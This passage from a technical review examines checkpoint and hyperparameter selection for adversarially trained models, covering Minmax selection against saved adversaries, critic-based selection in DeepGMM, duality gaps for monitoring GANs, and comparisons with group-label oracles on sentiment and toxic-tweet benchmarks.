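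Replacing adversaries with their weights leaves the scores unchanged, but discarding checkpoints can remove one that would later have scored better than the one kept. In the example, the pool contains ψ0, ψ1 and ψ2 after the second checkpoint. The maximum is 0.45 for θ1 and 0.50 for θ2, so θ2 is discarded. When ψ3 arrives with θ3, the maximum for θ1 rises to 0.60. The maximum for θ3 is 0.70, so θ1 is kept. Against the full pool, θ2 would have had a maximum of 0.55, which is lower than θ1's.

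Greedy-Minmax thus picks θ1, as full Minmax does once the filter has removed ψ3 because of how ψ3 distributes its weight. Greedy-Minmax does use ψ3, but only after discarding the checkpoint that ψ3 would have favored. Against the complete pool, its choice can equal the full Minmax choice but never beat it. Michel and colleagues found that the two rules selected about equally robust models in the one experiment that compared them. Keeping the validation losses of discarded checkpoints, another Tn numbers, would at least show whether a better one had been lost.

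### Comparing training runs

The same scores can help choose hyperparameters. The method of Michel and colleagues adds three: the adversary's learning rate, the temperature, and the number of recent batches it averages over to normalise the weights. Each setting requires a separate run with its own adversaries. Scoring each model only against the adversaries from its own run would favour runs with weak adversaries, because their tests are easier. For example, if the adversary's learning rate is very low, the adversary hardly moves from ψ0, every weight stays near one, and the supposed worst-case loss is almost the same as the average loss.

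Michel and colleagues therefore merge the pools when comparing θ₁, the best checkpoint of one run, with θ₂, the best of another. They test both models against the adversaries from both runs and keep the one with the lower maximum. They used this rule in toxic-tweet detection experiments to choose among adversary learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The filter matters even more here, because the run with the most extreme adversaries may determine the maximum for every model.

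They state the rule for two models. Applying it pair by pair to three or more can lead round in a circle, because each pair faces a different pool. Here is an invented case, with each model's highest error against the adversaries of each run:

| | Run A's adversaries | Run B's adversaries | Run C's adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Model C | 30% | 60% | 30% |

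Suppose we compare each pair of models only against the adversaries from their own two runs. Model A beats model B with a worst-case score of 30% to B's 60% (lower is better), and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The final choice then depends on the order of the comparisons. If we instead test every model against the adversaries from all three runs, each has a worst-case score of 60%, so the rule correctly produces a tie.

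### The same idea in causal estimation

Two years earlier, in a different field, *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis* (Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel, 2019) had already used a common pool for all runs. The paper estimates causal effects from data in which the cause is not random. One of its examples is how taking beta-blockers as prescribed affects heart disease. Patients who take their pills reliably also tend to look after their health in other ways, so a simple comparison exaggerates the benefit of the drug. It can help to use an instrument, which is a variable that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment, such as the price a patient pays for the prescription.

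Let X be the treatment, Y the outcome, Z the instrument and g(X; θ) the model's estimate of the causal effect. If g is correct, the residual Y − g(X; θ) averages zero at every value of Z. Its product with any function f(Z) must then average zero as well. The adversary in this method, DeepGMM, is a neural network f, the critic, that searches for a function for which the average is not zero. The model lowers and the critic raises

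U(θ, f) = mean[f(Z) · (Y − g(X; θ))] − ¼ · mean[f(Z)² · (Y − g(X; θ̃))²]

where θ̃ is a recent copy of θ that the gradient step treats as a constant. The second term prevents the critic from raising its score merely by multiplying f by a large number. Suppose that the first mean is 0.1 and the second, before the factor of ¼, is 0.2. The score is then 0.05. Doubling f lowers it to zero, and multiplying f by ten gives −4.

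Choosing a checkpoint by average held-out error would favor a wrong causal estimate, because the model that best predicts Y from X is the one that absorbs the misleading correlation. The true effect is unknown outside simulations, which leaves the critic's score for ranking checkpoints.

Bennett and colleagues run every hyperparameter setting for a fixed number of epochs, saving the model and the critic at regular intervals. They then pool the critics from all runs. Each saved model's score is its highest U on validation data over the entire pool, with θ̃ set to the model's own parameters. They choose the setting whose run contains the model with the lowest score. In the main text they describe maximising this quantity, but the appendix correctly treats lower as better, because the quantity measures a violation. They also recommend the score for early stopping within a run.

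Their storage method resembles the one in Greedy-Minmax but goes further. They save neither models nor critics, only the values of g and f on the validation data, which has 2,000 points in their small simulations and 20,000 in those with images. These values are enough to compute the complete table of scores, so every model is scored against every critic before any is eliminated. Obtaining the winning model's parameters requires either keeping a copy or training that setting again.

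DeepGMM also needs no separate filter for oversized critics, because the squared term gives them low or negative scores and they never attain the maximum. It had the lowest error in six of seven simulated scenarios, which supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

Its forerunner, *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2018), did not use held-out data to rank checkpoints. The adversary weighted 50 bell-shaped functions centred on clusters of instrument values. The paper showed three models from each run: the last one, the average over all training steps, and a "best" one with the smallest violation on the training data. The tables of results use the average, which avoids choosing a checkpoint. The convergence theorem also concerns the average, but it assumes a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which is not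 true of neural networks. Choosing the "best" model invites overfitting because its violation is measured on the training data.

### When the maximum has a formula

For some adversaries no pool is necessary, because the maximum has an exact formula. Suppose that the critic may be any function, up to a limit on its size, in a space built from a kernel k(z, z′), which measures how similar two instrument values are. The largest squared violation on n validation points is then

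(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢ · k(zᵢ, zⱼ) · ρⱼ

where ρᵢ is the residual at point i. The score is high if points with similar instrument values tend to have residuals of the same sign, which is what a systematic error in the causal estimate looks like. *Functional Generalized Empirical Likelihood Estimation for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2022) used this quantity on validation data to choose hyperparameters. *Bridging Local and Population Causal Effects* (2026) does the same for each of the two functions that its estimator has to learn, again with no saved critics.

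Computing the maximum exactly removes the doubt about the search, but we still have to choose which violations should count. *Estimation Beyond Data Reweighting* (2023) calls the choice of validation score for such methods ambiguous and compares two candidates, the kernel maximum above and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC responds to any statistical dependence between the residuals and the instrument, even when the residuals average zero at every instrument value but vary more at some values than at others. Using HSIC for early stopping and hyperparameter choice, with the hyperparameter grids and everything else unchanged, reduced the prediction error of three estimators, including DeepGMM, by a factor of 2 to 10.

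The worst reweighting under a KL limit can also be computed exactly, provided that the adversary may weight each example freely. The worst weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/τ*), and a simple numerical search finds the τ* at which the divergence equals the limit. The earlier CVaR example had ten losses: eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 3.0. If the limit is 0.87, τ* is about 1. The eight easy examples then get a weight of 0.35 each, the next gets 0.86 and the hardest gets 6.35, which raises the loss from a plain mean of 0.48 to 2.02. No other reweighting within the limit can raise this model's loss further, so testing it against weights computed for other checkpoints cannot reveal a higher loss. The pool is useful only when the search for each checkpoint's own worst case is incomplete.

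A learned adversary may miss the maximum, but it can still be preferable to the exact weights. Those depend only on the loss, so they rise for any difficult sentence, including mislabelled or odd ones. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, looked at one early checkpoint on the film reviews. Positive reviews that began with "so ," made up 9% of the tenth of validation sentences with the highest loss, but 26% of the tenth to which a learned adversary gave the most weight. The evidence comes from a single checkpoint, but it fits the idea that a neural network learns a shared pattern more easily than a collection of unrelated exceptions.

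### Ratio adversaries and the choice of loss

The learned adversary in that comparison was not a language model. Michel and colleagues had replaced it with a network that outputs the weight of an example directly:

r_ψ(x, y) ∝ exp(f_ψ(x, y))

Here f_ψ can be almost any network, usually of the same type as the classifier. This extends Minmax to images, where models that assign exact probabilities had been too slow. The experiments ran validation every 100 training steps on Waterbirds and every 1,000 on CelebA, so a run ended with roughly 110 saved adversaries on Waterbirds and 65 on CelebA. They used a greedy form of the criterion and kept the log 10 threshold.

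This network's outputs, unlike a language model's probabilities, do not sum to one by construction, so the method has to normalise the weights. Otherwise the adversary could raise the loss just by making every weight larger. During training, the method divides the weights by their sum within each batch. For the filter, the weights must instead average one, which requires multiplying the normalised weights by the number of examples. Without this step, no weight exceeds one, so the estimated divergence is never positive and the filter rejects nothing.

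The other change is to the loss ℓ. The 2021 criterion uses the training loss, normally cross-entropy. Michel and colleagues still train with that loss in the 2022 version, but they select checkpoints with the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. They report that this consistently worked better in preliminary experiments on the film reviews, but they don't explain why.

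A likely reason is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many ordinary ones, especially once an adversary has increased its weight. Suppose an adversary puts equal weight on ten sentences and none on the others. One checkpoint gives the correct label a probability of 95% on nine of them and 0.01% on the tenth. Another gives it 80% on six and 40% on four, and with two classes those four predictions are wrong. The mean cross-entropy is 0.97 for the first checkpoint and 0.50 for the second, but the error rates are 10% and 40%. Selection by cross-entropy would keep the second checkpoint, which makes four times as many mistakes. The zero-one loss is also closer to the final test in these experiments, which is worst-group accuracy.

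The saved adversaries were trained to raise cross-entropy, so after the switch to zero-one loss, the pool may not contain the reweighting that produces the most errors. Zero-one loss is also coarser. In this example the error rate can only change in steps of ten points, so two checkpoints may tie even if one is much closer to misclassifying another sentence.

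## Should each checkpoint face saved adversaries or a newly trained one?

A pool of saved adversaries gives only a lower bound on a checkpoint's worst-case loss. The pool covers a small part of the uncertainty set, and nearly all its members were trained against other checkpoints. Mixing them does not tighten the bound, because the loss under a mixture is an average of the losses under its members.

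The alternative is to freeze the checkpoint and train a new adversary against it. This too gives only a lower bound, but every step of the search targets that checkpoint. If the search starts from the strongest adversary in the pool and keeps the best one it finds, the adversary it returns will score at least as high on the search data as any in the pool.

### The duality gap

A worst-case error of 60% may mean that the model is poor or that the task is hard. To tell these apart, we would compare it with the minimax optimum V = min_θ max_ψ L(θ, ψ), the lowest worst-case loss that any model can achieve. A model's distance from V is its primal gap. V is usually unknown, but there is an upper bound on the primal gap that does not require it. The duality gap of a model θ and an adversary ψ is

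DG(θ, ψ) = max_ψ′ L(θ, ψ′) − min_θ′ L(θ′, ψ)

i.e. the loss once the adversary has responded as well as possible to the model, minus the loss once the model has responded as well as possible to the adversary. A model's loss under ψ alone cannot exceed its worst-case loss, so min_θ′ L(θ′, ψ) ≤ V, and therefore

max_ψ′ L(θ, ψ′) − V ≤ DG(θ, ψ)

If the three checkpoints and four adversaries in the previous section's made-up run were the whole game, V would be 0.55.

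| | Worst-case error | Lowest error of any model under the adversary saved with it | Duality gap | Primal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| θ2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| θ3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The bound holds in every row, but θ1 has the smallest duality gap even though θ2 is the best model. This is because the gap depends on both the model and its adversary, and θ1 is paired with the strongest adversary. Worst-case loss alone is a better score for choosing a checkpoint, because V is the same for every checkpoint. The duality gap is more useful for judging how much improvement is still possible, but the smallest possible gap can be above zero. In this game, no adversary pushes every model's error above 0.45, so no pair can have a gap below 0.10. A gap of zero requires an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing alone, and a game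 between neural networks may not have one.

Both terms also require a complete optimisation. With only a few gradient steps, the first term is too low and the second too high, so the estimate can fall below the primal gap it should bound. For example, if both searches start from θ3 and ψ3 and find no improvement, the estimate is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, although θ3 is 0.15 away from the optimum. If each search falls short by at most ε, adding 2ε restores the bound, but nobody knows ε for a neural network.

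### Newly trained adversaries in image generation

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a natural place to test this approach, because their training losses reveal little about progress. A GAN has a generator G, which turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator is the model and the discriminator the adversary:

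min_θ max_ψ ½ E[log D_ψ(x)] + ½ E[log(1 − D_ψ(G_θ(z)))]

Each player can undo the other's progress, so the losses may oscillate while the images improve. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed tracking the duality gap instead:

1. Split the data into a training set, an adversary-finding set and a test set.
2. Freeze the generator and the discriminator. On the adversary-finding set, train a copy of each against its frozen opponent for a fixed number of steps.
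3. Compute the two losses on the test set and subtract.

On three toy datasets with 8, 20 and 25 clusters of points, runs that covered every cluster ended with gaps of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.03. Unstable runs, which covered between one and three clusters, ended with gaps of 13, 1.22 and 12.09. In another experiment, the gap stayed low until about step 40,000 and then rose as the generator collapsed onto a few kinds of output. Grnarova and colleagues concluded that training should stop between steps 20,000 and 40,000.

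They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ from real ones in the features of a pretrained classifier, to compare four GAN variants on CIFAR-10. Ranking the variants by the duality gap or by the worst-case loss alone gave the same order as FID. For the variant without regularisation, however, the gap's correlation with FID during training was only 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the worst-case loss. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while its discriminator got worse, which is the problem with θ1 and θ2 above. The worst-case loss also agreed better than the gap with all three physical statistics they checked on simulated maps of cosmic matter.

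Searches of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps all gave the same ranking of five learning-rate combinations on the eight-cluster data. This was partly an easy test, since the two failed runs had gaps above 10 and the three good ones stayed below 0.1. The good runs also kept their order, though at 500 steps only 0.001 separated the best two. The size of the gap was less stable than the ranking, and for one failed run it rose from 10.84 to 13.7 as the search grew longer. In a one-dimensional problem small enough for an exhaustive search over generators, the quick estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with the nearly exact gap.

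### When the new search does not move

Starting each search from the current adversary saves time, but it can underestimate the worst-case loss. Gradient ascent stops wherever the gradient is zero, even at a minimum or a saddle point. Suppose a frozen model's loss is ψ² − ψ⁴, where ψ is the adversary's only parameter. At ψ = 0 both the gradient and the loss are zero, so a search that starts there returns a worst-case loss of 0. The true maximum is 0.25, near ψ = 0.71, and a search that started at 0.01 would find it.

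Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, showed that this happens in practice. The estimated gap settled near zero when GANs converged, but also when they diverged or collapsed. To fix this, they add a little random noise to a network's parameters before its search begins. With the noise, the estimate stayed near zero for runs that converged and settled at, or oscillated around, positive values for runs that failed. They set the noise to roughly the standard deviation of the network's weights. More noise raised the estimate even for converged GANs and made it vary more between trials.

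The original method does not always fail in this way. Grnarova and colleagues measured a clearly positive gap for a generator stuck on a single class of handwritten digits. But a gap near zero from a single, noiseless search is weak evidence that training has succeeded. (The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) lists a later extension, the proximal duality gap, intended for GAN training in general.)

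Sidheekh and colleagues also object to using saved opponents, because the worst one for a given checkpoint may never have appeared during training.

### Scoring generators against saved discriminators

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* that saved opponents can still be informative. They saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from one training run on photographs of house numbers and tested all 400 pairs. In each pair, the discriminator judged a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and the generator's score was the share of these images that the discriminator misjudged. A generator's average score across all discriminators followed training progress about as well as a measure based on a trained digit classifier.

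A score averaged over saved adversaries is less sensitive to one extreme adversary than the Minmax criterion, which takes a maximum, but it can hide a weakness that only one adversary detects. The average also depends on which pairings are included. When Olsson and colleagues left out pairings between distant points in the run, the average no longer tracked progress, but a chess rating system, which accounts for the strength of each opponent, still did.

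Some of the most informative omitted pairings matched early generators with later discriminators. Similarly, when Grnarova and colleagues used saved networks instead of training a new adversary, a mix of past and future opponents generally worked better than past opponents alone. This is a reason to prefer full Minmax to Greedy-Minmax, which may discard a checkpoint before training produces the adversaries against which it would have ranked well.

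A tournament among six generative models of house-number images also gave encouraging evidence for merging pools of discriminators. Discriminators from three of the models judged images from all six, one of which was not a GAN. The resulting ranking matched the ranking by a Fréchet distance except for the position of one model.

The method broke down on a toy problem that the generator could solve almost perfectly. From iteration 8,000 onwards, there was little left for the discriminator to detect, and discriminators saved after that point no longer gave useful judgments, even of earlier generators. Discriminators trained against ten past generators at once still did. A pool of saved discriminators may therefore become less useful for judging generators towards the end of a successful run, and adding more late discriminators would not fix this.

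### The cost for 50 checkpoints

Evaluating 50 checkpoints against the saved pool means computing 50 × 51 = 2,550 scores. Once the losses and weights are cached, this takes about 2.6 million multiplications for 1,000 validation examples, which is negligible. Training a new adversary for each checkpoint takes 20,000 gradient steps through a neural network, assuming 400 steps per adversary, as Sidheekh and colleagues used on images. Computing the full duality gap doubles the number of steps, because it also requires a search for the model's best response.

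The time needed to train a new adversary for each checkpoint depends on the adversary. Grnarova and colleagues took roughly seven seconds to compute one worst-case loss on CIFAR-10 with 150-step searches, so 50 checkpoints would take about six minutes. Michel and colleagues use a language model as the adversary. Retraining it for even one epoch at each of 50 checkpoints would take as much training as the adversary receives in an entire 50-epoch run.

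One could combine the two methods by running a new search only for the checkpoint with the lowest pool score. In the made-up run, the pool scores are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70. If a new adversary raises θ2's error to 0.58, θ2 is still the best, since new searches can only raise the other two scores. If it raises the error to 0.65, θ1 needs a search as well. With an exact search, this shortcut always picks the same checkpoint as 50 searches would, barring ties. With an inexact search, the shortcut may stop too soon because the search underestimated the leading checkpoint's worst-case error.

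### Which data should the new adversary see?

An adversary that trains on the validation set can exploit accidents of that sample, and the score then comes out too high. An example by Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, illustrates how this can distort a choice. Let the model be a number θ between 0 and 1. After rescaling the adversary's variable to a, the mean loss on a sample is

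L(θ, a) = ½θ² − θ + θ(s·a − ½a²)

where s is an accident of the sample, distributed approximately as a standard normal variable. In the whole population s is zero, so the adversary can do no better than a = 0, the worst-case loss is ½θ² − θ, and the best model is θ = 1. On the sample, the adversary chooses a = s, which adds ½s²θ to the loss. Suppose that s = 1 and we have two checkpoints:

| | Worst-case loss on the sample | True worst-case loss |
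|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| θ = 1 | 0 | −0.500 |

Selecting on the sample gives θ = 0.5, the best of all models on that sample. The usual generalisation error, population loss minus sample loss, is −0.25, which does not reveal that the model is 0.125 from the optimum. Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore argue for studying the primal gap, which does measure this shortfall. More data would not help in this example, because the adversary's range widens as the sample grows. That makes the example artificial, but a flexible adversary on a small validation set could cause a milder version of the same problem.

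Grnarova and colleagues split the data three ways so that the adversary is evaluated on examples it was not trained on. Once the adversary is fixed, its loss on fresh data is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, which cannot exceed the true worst case. However, each part of the split has fewer examples. Saved adversaries have an advantage here because they learned from the training set, and only the choice of the strongest depends on the validation data.

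Perturbations of single inputs are an exception. Each image has its own δ, so the adversary has no shared parameters that could fit the whole sample. Ozdaglar and colleagues show that the usual generalisation error is an adequate measure in this case. This may be another reason why Rice and colleagues could use just 1,000 validation images to choose a checkpoint almost as good as the test-set oracle's.

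For adversaries with shared parameters, Ozdaglar and colleagues bound how much the primal gap can grow between the training data and the population. If the loss is concave in the adversary's parameters, the expected increase is at most

2C_p√(Lℓε) + Lε + 4L*C_e/√n

Here ε measures stability, which is how far the trained parameters move when one of the n training examples changes. L, L* and ℓ bound how steep and how curved the loss is. C_p and C_e measure how far from zero the adversary's best parameters can lie, in the population and on the sample respectively. A stronger adversary thus weakens the guarantee.

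### How long to train, in theory

Stability also links generalisation to training length, because a longer run gives each example more chances to influence the result. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, derived an explicit stopping time for the proximal point method. Each step of this method solves a minimax problem with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the adversary's, the average of the first T models has a worst-case loss on new data that exceeds the optimum by at most about

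ηLL_wT/n + D²/(2ηT)

where η controls the step size, D is the distance from the starting point to the solution, and L and L_w limit the steepness of the loss. The left term is the generalisation error, which grows with training. The right term is the remaining optimisation error, which shrinks. Their sum is lowest at

T = √(nD² / (2η²LL_w))

so four times as much data doubles the best training length. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, and D is unknown in practice. The formula explains why an optimum can exist, but someone training a network still has to find it with held-out data.

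Simple gradient descent for the model with gradient ascent for the adversary can generalise much worse than the proximal point method. In a test with 1,000 samples of a 50-dimensional Gaussian, its generalisation error grew exponentially for 15,000 steps, until the parameters hit their imposed limits. The proximal point method's error stayed below 0.5 throughout.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained GANs for 100,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with either 1 or 100 discriminator steps per generator step. With one step, training and test losses stayed close. With 100 steps, a large gap appeared between them after iteration 30,000 and grew until about 60,000. Farnia and Ozdaglar also raised the discriminator's learning rate fivefold in the 100-step version, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

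Selection needs a strong adversary, but a partly trained one can be better for training, as in the small example above. Training starts at θ = 0 and a = 0 with a step size of 1. If both players take one gradient step together, the adversary has not yet adapted to the sample, and the model reaches θ = 1, the true optimum. If the adversary first maximises fully, with s = 1, the model reaches θ = 0.5.

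Existing theory is still mostly about convex–concave problems. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Zeng, Lei and Ying, 2026) extends it to training with systematically distorted gradients, such as those produced by clipping large ones, and proves that the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper's measure, the weak primal-dual risk, averages over random training runs before the adversary chooses, so a bound on it doesn't guarantee the performance of the one checkpoint that is kept. Suppose that half of all runs produce a model with 60% error on group A and none on group B, and the other half do the reverse. Every model has a worst-group error of 60%, but the average error on each group is 30%, so an adversary that must choose a group before seeing the model can cause only 30%.

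### Stopping because the training problem is solved

In operations research, it is often possible to prove that an optimisation has finished. Tian and Zeng (2026), in *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give such a method for choosing, for example, an inventory plan under uncertain demand. It keeps a finite list of scenarios and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the best decision when the adversary may use only distributions over the listed scenarios. With fewer options for the adversary, the resulting cost cannot exceed the true minimax optimum.
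2. Freeze this decision and find the worst distribution in the whole uncertainty set. If the decision violates a constraint under it, add that distribution's scenarios to the list and repeat. If not, the decision is optimal.

Step 2 is like training a new adversary, except that the search is exact. Step 1 resembles using a pool of saved adversaries, but its list contains scenarios without fixed weights, so the adversary can reweight them for each new decision. When the aim is to minimise a worst-case loss, step 1 gives a lower bound on the optimum and step 2 gives an upper bound. The primal gap is at most the difference between these bounds, so the user can stop once that difference is small enough.

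Neither step can be done exactly for a neural network. Even if both could, the certificate would only show when the training problem was solved, which may not be when held-out performance peaks. The long CelebA runs of Sagawa and colleagues nearly solved the training problem but still misclassified most of the worst test group. On CIFAR-10, the most robust checkpoint came long before training error stopped falling, so a certificate would have come too late, if at all.

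The difference matters less when the uncertainty set contains the distribution on which the model will be used, because the certificate then covers new data too. A set that only reweights the training examples can't contain that distribution if new inputs differ from all the old ones. A Wasserstein set, one of the types that Tian and Zeng consider, can contain it because it also lets the examples move a limited distance.

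## How close does minimax selection come to an oracle?

No such certificate exists for a neural classifier, so researchers judge a selection rule by comparing its choice with that of an oracle, which has information the rule lacks. They use a dataset whose groups they know and hide the group labels from the rule.

The word "oracle" has several meanings in these papers. The group-label oracle keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set whose groups are known. Training is unchanged, so the difference between its choice and the Minmax choice measures the effect of selection alone. Anyone who can obtain group labels for a validation set can use this oracle in practice. The test-set oracle, which Rice and colleagues used as a reference point, selects a checkpoint on the same data used for the final score, so that score is too optimistic. Michel and colleagues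 use "Oracle DRO" for a training method, group DRO on the true groups, followed by selection on worst-group validation accuracy. A gap between Oracle DRO and a model selected by Minmax therefore combines the effects of training and selection.

### Stopping and tuning on the film reviews

The most direct comparison uses the film-review task, which Michel and colleagues call BiasedSST. Its sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A classifier that looks only for the added phrase "so ," is right 95% of the time, but it gets every sentence wrong in two of the four groups, positive sentences with the phrase and negative sentences without it. Ordinary training produces almost the same result, with 95.1% average accuracy and 2.2% on the worst group in the test set.

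Michel and colleagues used their method, parametric DRO (P-DRO), to train a small recurrent classifier against a six-layer language model for 50 epochs. They compared stopping rules with the hyperparameters fixed, and used seven settings to compare rules for choosing hyperparameters. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the validation set, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Selection rule | Choosing the checkpoint | Choosing the hyperparameters |
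|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 31.0% ± 12.2 |
| Minmax without the KL filter | 25.2% ± 13.0 | 28.6% ± 12.4 |
| Minmax with the filter | 31.3% ± 10.1 | 35.7% ± 11.5 |
| Greedy-Minmax with the filter | 32.2% ± 11.2 | – |
| Group-label oracle | 51.0% ± 5.0 | 38.3% ± 13.0 |

Average error was a poor stopping criterion because in every run it selected a checkpoint that got every example in the worst group wrong. Minmax with the filter reached about 60% of the oracle's accuracy. Minmax and the oracle chose from the same 50 checkpoints, so Minmax missed better ones.

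The hyperparameter results are much closer together. Average error is only seven points behind the oracle, and Minmax without the filter does slightly worse. One likely reason is that a robust stopping rule had already picked the checkpoint within each run, which would leave no complete failures to choose from. The paper does not say which rule it used. The differences are also smaller than the spread between runs.

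### Do the figures agree with each other?

The oracle's 19-point lead would probably shrink on new data, because these accuracies come from the same validation set the oracle uses to choose its checkpoint. When a group is small, the highest-scoring checkpoint's accuracy is partly due to chance. Minmax uses the same sentences but not their group labels, so it benefits less from chance.

The stopping figures also seem to come from a different training setting than the one stated. According to the paper, the adversary's learning rate λ was 10⁻⁴, the temperature τ was 0.01, and k, the number of recent batches used to normalise the adversary's weights, was 5. An appendix gives results for this setting and six variations. The stopping figures for Greedy-Minmax and the oracle exactly match the appendix row for k = 10, including the standard deviations.

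| Setting | Greedy-Minmax | Group-label oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated (λ = 10⁻⁴, τ = 0.01, k = 5) | 44.7% | 50.4% | 89% |
| λ = 10⁻⁵ | 28.6% | 45.1% | 63% |
| λ = 10⁻³ | 25.6% | 38.7% | 66% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.7% | 50.0% | 79% |
| τ = 0.001 | 44.7% | 50.9% | 88% |
| k = 1 | 42.0% | 49.6% | 85% |
| k = 10 | 32.2% | 51.0% | 63% |

Minmax is therefore weakest in the headline comparison and strongest in the stated setting, where it comes within six points of the oracle. The oracle finds a checkpoint with about 50% accuracy at all three values of k, so good checkpoints exist in each case, but Greedy-Minmax falls from 44.7% at k = 5 to 32.2% at k = 10. The adversaries saved at k = 10 are probably worse at distinguishing good checkpoints from bad ones.

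The hyperparameter figures are harder to reconcile. An oracle that chooses the best setting in each run cannot have a lower mean than any fixed setting, yet four of the seven settings in this table score higher than the oracle's 38.3%. A random pick from the seven would average 36.8%, which is more than Minmax achieved with the filter. Either the two tables describe different runs or one of them contains an error. In both cases, they are weak evidence that Minmax can tune an adversary. (The figure for Minmax without the filter equals the row for λ = 10⁻⁵, as it would if the rule had chosen the slowest adversary every time.)

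Later versions do not settle the matter. Michel's thesis, from July 2021, reprints the tables and again gives k = 5. The example command in a public copy of the code, *P-DRO*, also uses k = 5, with five repeated runs, but the command does not show which runs produced the published table.

The worst group seems to have had about 23 sentences. Neither the paper nor the code gives the group sizes, so this is inferred from the accuracies. Before rounding to one decimal, six of the 18 different non-zero accuracies in these tables are multiples of 1/115 (25.22% is 29/115, for example, and 32.17% is 37/115). By chance, only about one two-decimal percentage in 87 would fit. A worst group of 23 sentences, averaged over five runs, would explain the pattern, since 115 is 5 × 23. The treebank's usual validation set has 872 sentences, about half of them positive, so the 5% of either class that goes against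 the shortcut would be about 22. Entries that do not fit, such as 50.95% and 44.74%, could come from settings in which the other small group was the worst in some runs.

If it is right, one more correct sentence in one run raises the score by 0.87 points, which is exactly the difference between full Minmax and Greedy-Minmax. The filter's six-point gain in the stopping comparison is seven more correct answers over five runs, and the oracle's lead over filtered Minmax in the hyperparameter comparison is three more.

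### Selection with group labels on toxic tweets

Michel and colleagues also tested P-DRO on two collections of tweets. DWMW17 has 25,000 tweets, labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. FDCL18 has 100,000, labeled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam. An automatic classifier assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other. Each combination of label and variety is a group, which gives 12 groups in DWMW17 and 16 in FDCL18.

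They selected the models twice, first without group labels and then with the group-label oracle. Without labels, P-DRO used Minmax to choose both the checkpoint and the adversary's learning rate. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the oracle no longer has the advantage of being scored on the same validation data used for selection.

| Training method | DWMW17, no labels | DWMW17, oracle | FDCL18, no labels | FDCL18, oracle |
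|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.2% | 53.2% | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| Worst automatically found topic | 45.3% | 52.0% | 16.5% | 34.8% |
| Exact reweighting under a KL limit | 54.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% | 43.1% |
| P-DRO | 69.1% | 63.1% | 30.3% | 47.6% |

On FDCL18, selecting with group labels improved every method by 14 to 26 points. Ordinary training selected with labels did slightly better than P-DRO selected without them, although P-DRO's result varied by ten points between runs. Someone with a limited budget might therefore gain as much from labelling a validation set as from training an adversary. P-DRO selected with labels came closest to Oracle DRO, at 47.6% compared with 55.2%. P-DRO's gain came with a five-point drop in average accuracy.

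On DWMW17, Minmax selection without group labels brought P-DRO's robust accuracy within six points of Oracle DRO's 74.5%. Selecting with the group-label oracle instead lowered P-DRO's robust accuracy. Average accuracy also fell, from 69.7% to 63.1%, so there was no trade-off between the two.

In their 2022 follow-up, Michel and colleagues used Minmax to select models trained against ratio adversaries, and compared them with Oracle DRO:

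| Worst-group test accuracy | Ratio adversary, Minmax | Oracle DRO |
|---|---|---|
| FDCL18 | 53.5% | 55.2% |
| Waterbirds | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| BiasedSST | 50.7% | 67.7% |
| CelebA | 55.8% | 89.2% |

On FDCL18, the new method nearly closed the gap to the oracle without group labels, and it beat P-DRO even when the P-DRO model was selected using those labels. The 33-point gap on CelebA could come from training, selection or both.

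In the follow-up, average-loss training on BiasedSST has a worst-group accuracy of 2.2% in the main results but 33.0% in a test of batch sizes, and the paper does not explain the difference. Average accuracy is three points lower in the batch-size test, as expected if a group-label oracle chose the checkpoint there. If so, selection alone raised worst-group accuracy by 31 points.

### Why can an oracle lose?

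The group-label oracle guarantees the highest worst-group accuracy only on the validation set. Its choice may do worse on the test set if the validation score is noisy or if the two scores measure different things, and both may have happened on DWMW17.

Only 6% of the dataset's tweets are hate speech. A validation set of 2,500 tweets would contain about 150 of them, divided unevenly among four varieties of English. The smallest of these groups might determine every checkpoint's score. For the test scores, Michel and colleagues merged all groups with fewer than 100 tweets into one. They do not mention doing this for validation, so the oracle may have been optimising for a tiny group that the test did not score separately.

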